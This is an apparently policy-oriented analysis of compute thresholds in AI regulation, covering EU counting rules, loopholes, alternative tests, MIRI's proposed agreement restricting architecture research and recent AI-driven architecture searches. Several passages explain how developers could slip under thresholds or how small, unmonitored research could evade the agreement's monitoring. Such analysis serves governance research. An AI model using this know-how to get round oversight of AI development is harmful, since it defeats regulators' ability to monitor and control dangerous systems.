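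The instructions to the department favour raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, because the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier". The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. Compute meets those conditions better than capability tests. The law mentions technological developments in general but doesn't list efficiency among the factors to weigh, so the department could follow its instructions without ever checking whether models trained with less than 10^26 operations can now have dangerous capabilities that used to require more.

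### What counts as training compute

Changing a threshold achieves little if developers can choose which compute to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with the exceptions shown below.

| Computation | Does the EU count it? |
|---|---|
| Experts that a token doesn't use | No, because the count covers only operations performed |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
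| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Research that leads to more efficient methods | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
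| Inference after release | No |

The rule on discarded data matters most for models trained on their own answers. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Training takes 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the answers takes 7.4 × 10^23. If the developer left out the compute used to generate the discarded answers, the total would be less than a third as large.

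Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14%. They also considered it impractical to recount compute after every round of post-training. That was a reasonable shortcut, but post-training has grown, and DeepSeek has reported spending more than 10% of pre-training cost on it for V3.2. California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors count post-training compute, which is now the better rule. Even a complete count understates the effect of post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

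Merging combines the parameters of several models into one and takes almost no computation. The EU's rule adds together the compute used to train the original models, so merging two that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold although neither original was. If 5 × 10^24 FLOP of each original's compute went into the same base model, counting the base once reduces the total to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines don't address this case, but counting the base once makes more sense because the developer performed that computation once.

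The exemption for teacher models leaves a larger gap, which New York's legislators tried to close. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 also covers models that developers train by distilling a frontier model.

The research exemption directly favours new architectures. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments to find a better design, train the final model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and report only the second figure. Counting the compute used in experiments would be difficult, because one discovery can benefit many later models while failed experiments benefit none. The Commission exempts compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", and it's unclear whether the exemption still applies when AI agents run the experiments and choose the design.

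A model can become more capable when it reasons for longer, but *Beyond Training* points out that no current regime imposes duties based on inference compute. A threshold for total inference compute would be a poor solution because the total depends on how popular a model is, so a weak chatbot with many users would soon pass it. Evaluators could instead test each covered model with the most inference compute that a well-funded user could buy.

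All these rules depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no regime has an independent technical way to check the figures or detect undisclosed runs. Even honest figures can be wrong by enough to put a developer on the wrong side of a threshold. With the EU's 30% margin, a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Compute as a first filter

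Supporters of compute thresholds defend them for a limited purpose. Heim and Koessler want compute to determine which models developers must report and test, and test results to determine which safeguards those models need. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise calls the threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and says it needs a mechanism for updates. Compute is useful as a filter because it tends to rise with capability and developers can easily calculate it before training starts. Cloud companies could in principle confirm the amount without seeing the model. Because compute also tracks cost, a threshold spares most small developers.

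Heim and Koessler add that evasion is difficult, because a developer that cuts compute generally gets a weaker model. But this makes evasion difficult only for developers far above the threshold. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern transformer, cutting a run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP raises the reducible part of the loss by 24%. Cutting it from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 raises it by only 1.7%, so a developer just above the threshold can avoid the duties with a slightly weaker model. A developer with a much better architecture doesn't have to accept a weaker model.

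Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) sets out the opposing case. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules. It argues that capability also depends on data, post-training and architecture, and that risk depends on both a model's capabilities and how people use it. It expects developers to game thresholds and regulators to neglect harms from smaller models. As evidence that compute is a poor guide, it lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 (8 billion parameters), which outperforms BLOOM (176 billion).

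That evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameter counts, not compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than training a 176-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Cohere's recommendations are more convincing than its example. It recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP, and the Commission has since supplied many of those rules.

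Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that a FLOP threshold steers developers towards designs that need less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety. They also fear that some developers will stop training at the threshold and release models that are more error-prone than necessary. By the calculation above, a model that would have ended up just over the threshold would lose very little quality if its developer stopped there, so the larger problem is that the model would escape scrutiny. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still accept the need for a clear numerical rule, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether it covered them.

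Most of these objections apply to compute as a final measure of risk, which Heim and Koessler don't propose. The one that also applies to compute as a filter is that efficient models fall below the threshold. How serious this is depends on whether another test would catch them.

### Testing the alternatives on two models

In a hypothetical example, a small company trains Model A with 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a design with an efficiency gain of 3, and a large company trains Model B with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the older reference design. Model A's effective compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so it's probably more capable than Model B, but the EU's threshold covers only Model B.

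| Test | Model A (efficient) | Model B (older design) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| Effective compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| Capability tests | Covered if testers find a dangerous capability | Covered if testers find a dangerous capability |
| At least a tenth of the largest run's compute | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer spending above $1 billion | Not covered | Probably covered |
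| Case-by-case designation | Covered once officials learn of it | Covered only if officials see a reason |

**Effective compute** corrects for architecture directly, but only if the gain is measured accurately. If Model A's true gain were 1.2 instead of 3, its effective compute would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the rule wouldn't cover it. Developers would also have an incentive to choose a reference design that made their gain look small. A regulator could prevent that by publishing one reference design and one set of training text, then keeping both fixed for several years. Even so, a gain is much harder to check than a FLOP count, so effective compute is more useful for deciding which models below the threshold to examine more closely than for setting the threshold itself.

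**Capability tests** come closer to measuring danger and work for any architecture. However, they happen after at least some of the training, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Heim and Koessler note that it's particularly hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. Testing every model thoroughly would be too expensive, so officials would still need a cheap way to choose which ones to test.

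A threshold based on **rank among current models** would rise automatically as the largest training runs grow. Heim and Koessler give the example of setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, just below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A run ten times larger would then exempt every model of GPT-5's size, though those models would be no safer than before. Developers also couldn't tell whether the rule covered them without knowing how much compute their rivals had used. Rank works for giving governments an early look at new capabilities, but not for controlling a capability that stays dangerous after better models appear.

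**Developer spending** can include research that a FLOP count leaves out. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers money spent on development, training, modification, security and evaluation. But the bill uses spending only to add duties for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, and a small company with an efficient design would fall below both thresholds.

A cost threshold would also exempt training runs it once covered as computing gets cheaper, even if the compute threshold stayed the same. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that New York's definition, as signed, required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If computing becomes 1.41× cheaper each year, the same run will cost about $100 million after one year and $70 million after two, when the definition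 would no longer cover it.

**Case-by-case designation** can cover Model A without covering every other model of its size. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as capabilities, the quality of the training data and the number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. But officials have to know about the model first, and they may learn of it only after release. LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

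Designation would work much better with the reporting duty proposed in the previous section, because developers would have to disclose large gains before a run above 10^24 FLOP. A notification threshold at that level would be a tenth of the EU's present one, leaving room for a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about two years of progress at 3× a year. Hundreds of models might cross it, but developers would only have to file a short form for each. Officials could then select models for capability tests and apply the expensive duties according to the results. They should review the notification threshold every year and be able to raise or lower it, because at 3× a year, each year of delay triples the effective compute a model can have without crossing it.

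## Restricting research on new architectures

Under a notification threshold of 10^24 FLOP, officials would learn when a developer was about to use a new design in a large run, but someone would already have discovered the design with far less compute. Some researchers want governments to prevent such discoveries, but limits on compute alone would probably prevent few of them. A ban on the research would be hard to verify, and harder if AI systems can run the experiments.

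### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the models. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform that many operations in under four hours.

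A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP to develop, because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips. For example, researchers developed ZeRO, a method for splitting training across chips, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

For the other innovations, the compute used in the experiments grew 2.53× a year. Hardware speed grew 2.14× a year, but computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3×, so researchers were also spending more.

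Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under strict compute caps. Limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out about half. Even these figures overstate the effect, since researchers under a cap would waste less compute and could run their chips for longer. But if the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

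The study covers only published successes, so it leaves out failed experiments, closed developers' secret methods, and later work to confirm that an innovation still helps in large models. The last omission matters most for architecture, because some gains, like much of the transformer's, appear only at large scale. Under a cap, researchers might invent a design with such gains but drop it because they couldn't test it at that scale. A cap could therefore delay the adoption of new architectures more than Barnett's count suggests.

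### MIRI's proposed agreement

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed restricting the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers could do so safely, which might take decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s in one place outside monitored facilities.

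Scher and colleagues give three reasons why limits on training would erode without limits on research. The first is that the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would drop below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

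Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by 7.2×, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues give a far higher figure for large training runs, which strengthens the point. The third reason is that an approach other than deep learning might succeed with much less compute.

Article VIII of the agreement would restrict new training methods for general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. It would also restrict methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned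 research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

It is unclear how many new architectures this would cover. An earlier draft, *Article VIII*, restricted any improvement in frontier-model methods that made AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. That would have included a 1.3× gain from new connections between layers, or a smaller key-value cache. The word "dramatically" in the later text suggests that it would exclude such changes but cover something like a mixture of experts. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The technical body would have to decide which reading applied.

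Under Article IX, an agency in each country would keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations, and give people a secure way to report banned discoveries they made by accident. To check on one another, the United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Under the earlier draft, *Article IX*, the two countries could also have monitored these researchers' "whereabouts".

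Scher and colleagues think restricting this research is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

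### Objections to restricting research

A ban on publishing and teaching would restrict academic freedom, and in the United States it might violate the constitutional protection of speech. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that it's necessary here because AI improves through both compute and better methods, so capabilities could keep rising if only one were limited. They point out that since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. In 1975, biologists also adopted voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments.

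The nuclear precedent for restricting research has two weaknesses. Scher and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. Nuclear controls also rely heavily on restricting access to uranium and plutonium. The closest equivalent in AI is restricting access to chips, so the precedent supports the agreement's chip restrictions better than its ban on research.

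Restrictions could also hold back research that makes AI safer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and can help detect misuse. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and automatic tests select the best versions. The search closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. A broad ban on automated architecture search would prevent such work.

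Scher and colleagues would allow research on specific applications and some restricted research under monitoring, so work on probes could probably continue. It's less clear whether they would allow a new general-purpose architecture that was easier to monitor but also more efficient. A halt would also deny safety researchers more capable models to study. Scher and colleagues reply that such models might be uncontrollable or unable to solve the hardest safety problems quickly, so relying on them would be risky.

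Architecture research can also leave few visible signs. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored in one place, can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% of their peak speed, which is 5,000 times the compute used in the transformer paper's experiments. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but acknowledge that a small one might involve only a few people and common hardware. They would rely on interviews, inspections, and offers of asylum and money to whistleblowers.

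They also expect legal restrictions to deter most researchers, who want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That is plausible, and an end to open publication would also slow the spread of new designs. But the restrictions would do little to assure either the United States or China that the other wasn't running a small secret programme. Checking monitored training runs for new methods would reveal a discovery only after someone had used it in such a run.

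Countries outside the agreement could also continue the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose denying AI chips to countries that stay out, offering access to those that join, and imposing sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, member countries could disrupt a dangerous project.

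Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because the chips those states already have are probably sufficient. A country outside the agreement that was denied chips could therefore keep finding better architectures, although it might not be able to use them to train the largest models. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

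### What AI systems have discovered so far

AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to training language models is faster code. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The network still does the same calculation, so this is not a new architecture. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, which could also have been done without a new architecture.

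*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for new architectures by having language models propose designs, write the code, train small models and analyse the results. Xu and colleagues applied it to linear attention, which replaces the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size state. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with about 20 million parameters, using roughly 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per experiment. It then tested about 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues describe 105 of them as state of the art. The project took about 20,000 chip-hours.

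The result is less impressive than the count of 105 suggests. Xu and colleagues trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet, the human design the search started from. All five trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory. Since every model trained on the same number of tokens, the higher scores don't show that the new designs save compute. Most of the ideas in the 105 designs came from human papers or earlier experiments, and a language model that classified them counted only 6.6% as original. Xu and colleagues published their code and repeated part of the search themselves, but a repeat by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

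*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Meta. Eleven AI agents had 24 hours to combine standard components into new designs, which they tested in models with millions of parameters. The researchers then scaled the best designs to up to 3 billion parameters. Two of the 14 resulting architectures were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than the design of Meta's Llama 3.2. *Composer* (Acun, 2026) reports that an earlier search program had already found designs up to about 2% more accurate, so the agents may have added little. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* notes that people chose the components and the tests, and that Meta had released no code or parameters when its paper appeared.

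The most recent project is a better test because it compares models at equal training compute. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code if the proposal passed. The agents kept private notes but shared their results. In total, the agents tested 63 designs at 150 million parameters.

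The winning design adds a single vector to the matrix that linear attention uses as its memory. The vector stores information that is useful for any query, and the matrix stores information that depends on the query. One agent introduced the vector and two others refined it. A later version updated the matrix first, which made retrieval worse, so a fourth agent reversed the order. In the final design, the vector corrects as much of the prediction error as it can, and the matrix then corrects the rest.

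At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design did better in every category than Gated DeltaNet-2, the human design it modified. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2% lower on Wikipedia text, and it averaged 54.5% on common-sense tests, compared with 52.7% for Gated DeltaNet-2. The older Gated DeltaNet also beat Gated DeltaNet-2 by about a point on those tests, so some of the gain could be chance. The search may also have favoured designs that suited its own quick tests. At 150 million parameters, the winning design gained 21 points on the quick retrieval test but 4 on the full one. Liu and colleagues ran all the evaluations themselves.

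AI systems can therefore find modest improvements to known designs in small models. These projects don't show that an AI system can find a change as important as the transformer, or that the improvements would also work at frontier scale.

### How automation would change what to monitor

Even modest automated discoveries would make MIRI's proposal harder to enforce. By the 6 × N × D rule, each of the 63 designs that Liu and colleagues tested took about 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP to train, or 8.5 × 10^20 in total. Training the winner and three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters took another 3.1 × 10^21. No single run came near the proposed monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed could have done all this training in about a week.

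The total leaves out the compute used to run the agents. GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, so its provider could in principle notice someone using it for restricted research, but this would be difficult because much of the work looks like ordinary programming. Developers' voluntary reports on automated research wouldn't reveal what their customers were doing.

Open-weight models would remove even that check. In later tests, Xu and colleagues ran ASI-Arch with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the system again found small designs that beat DeltaNet. At four bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up 142 GB and fits on two H100s. Someone could therefore run both the agents and the experiments on the 16 chips that MIRI's proposal leaves unmonitored.

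Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that once AI can substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. They didn't think the models of August 2025 were clearly capable enough to require this. The results from late 2026 are too modest to show that AI has reached that level, but they make it less safe to assume that it hasn't.

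Automation could also greatly increase the number of people inspectors need to watch. MIRI's plan depends on expertise being rare. If agents supplied most of the expertise, inspectors might have to consider anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, a group that Scher and colleagues put in the millions or tens of millions. For now, specialists choose the problem, the baseline and the tests, so the number of people who could run a useful search is much smaller.

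An organisation's total compute would become more informative than its largest training run. In ASI-Arch, the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, so organisations with many chips should find the most. A threshold for single runs would miss thousands of small experiments that a monthly limit on total FLOP would cover. The limit would have to be very low, however. Barnett gives 10^21 FLOP a month as an example, but Liu and colleagues could have trained all 63 designs in one month without exceeding it.
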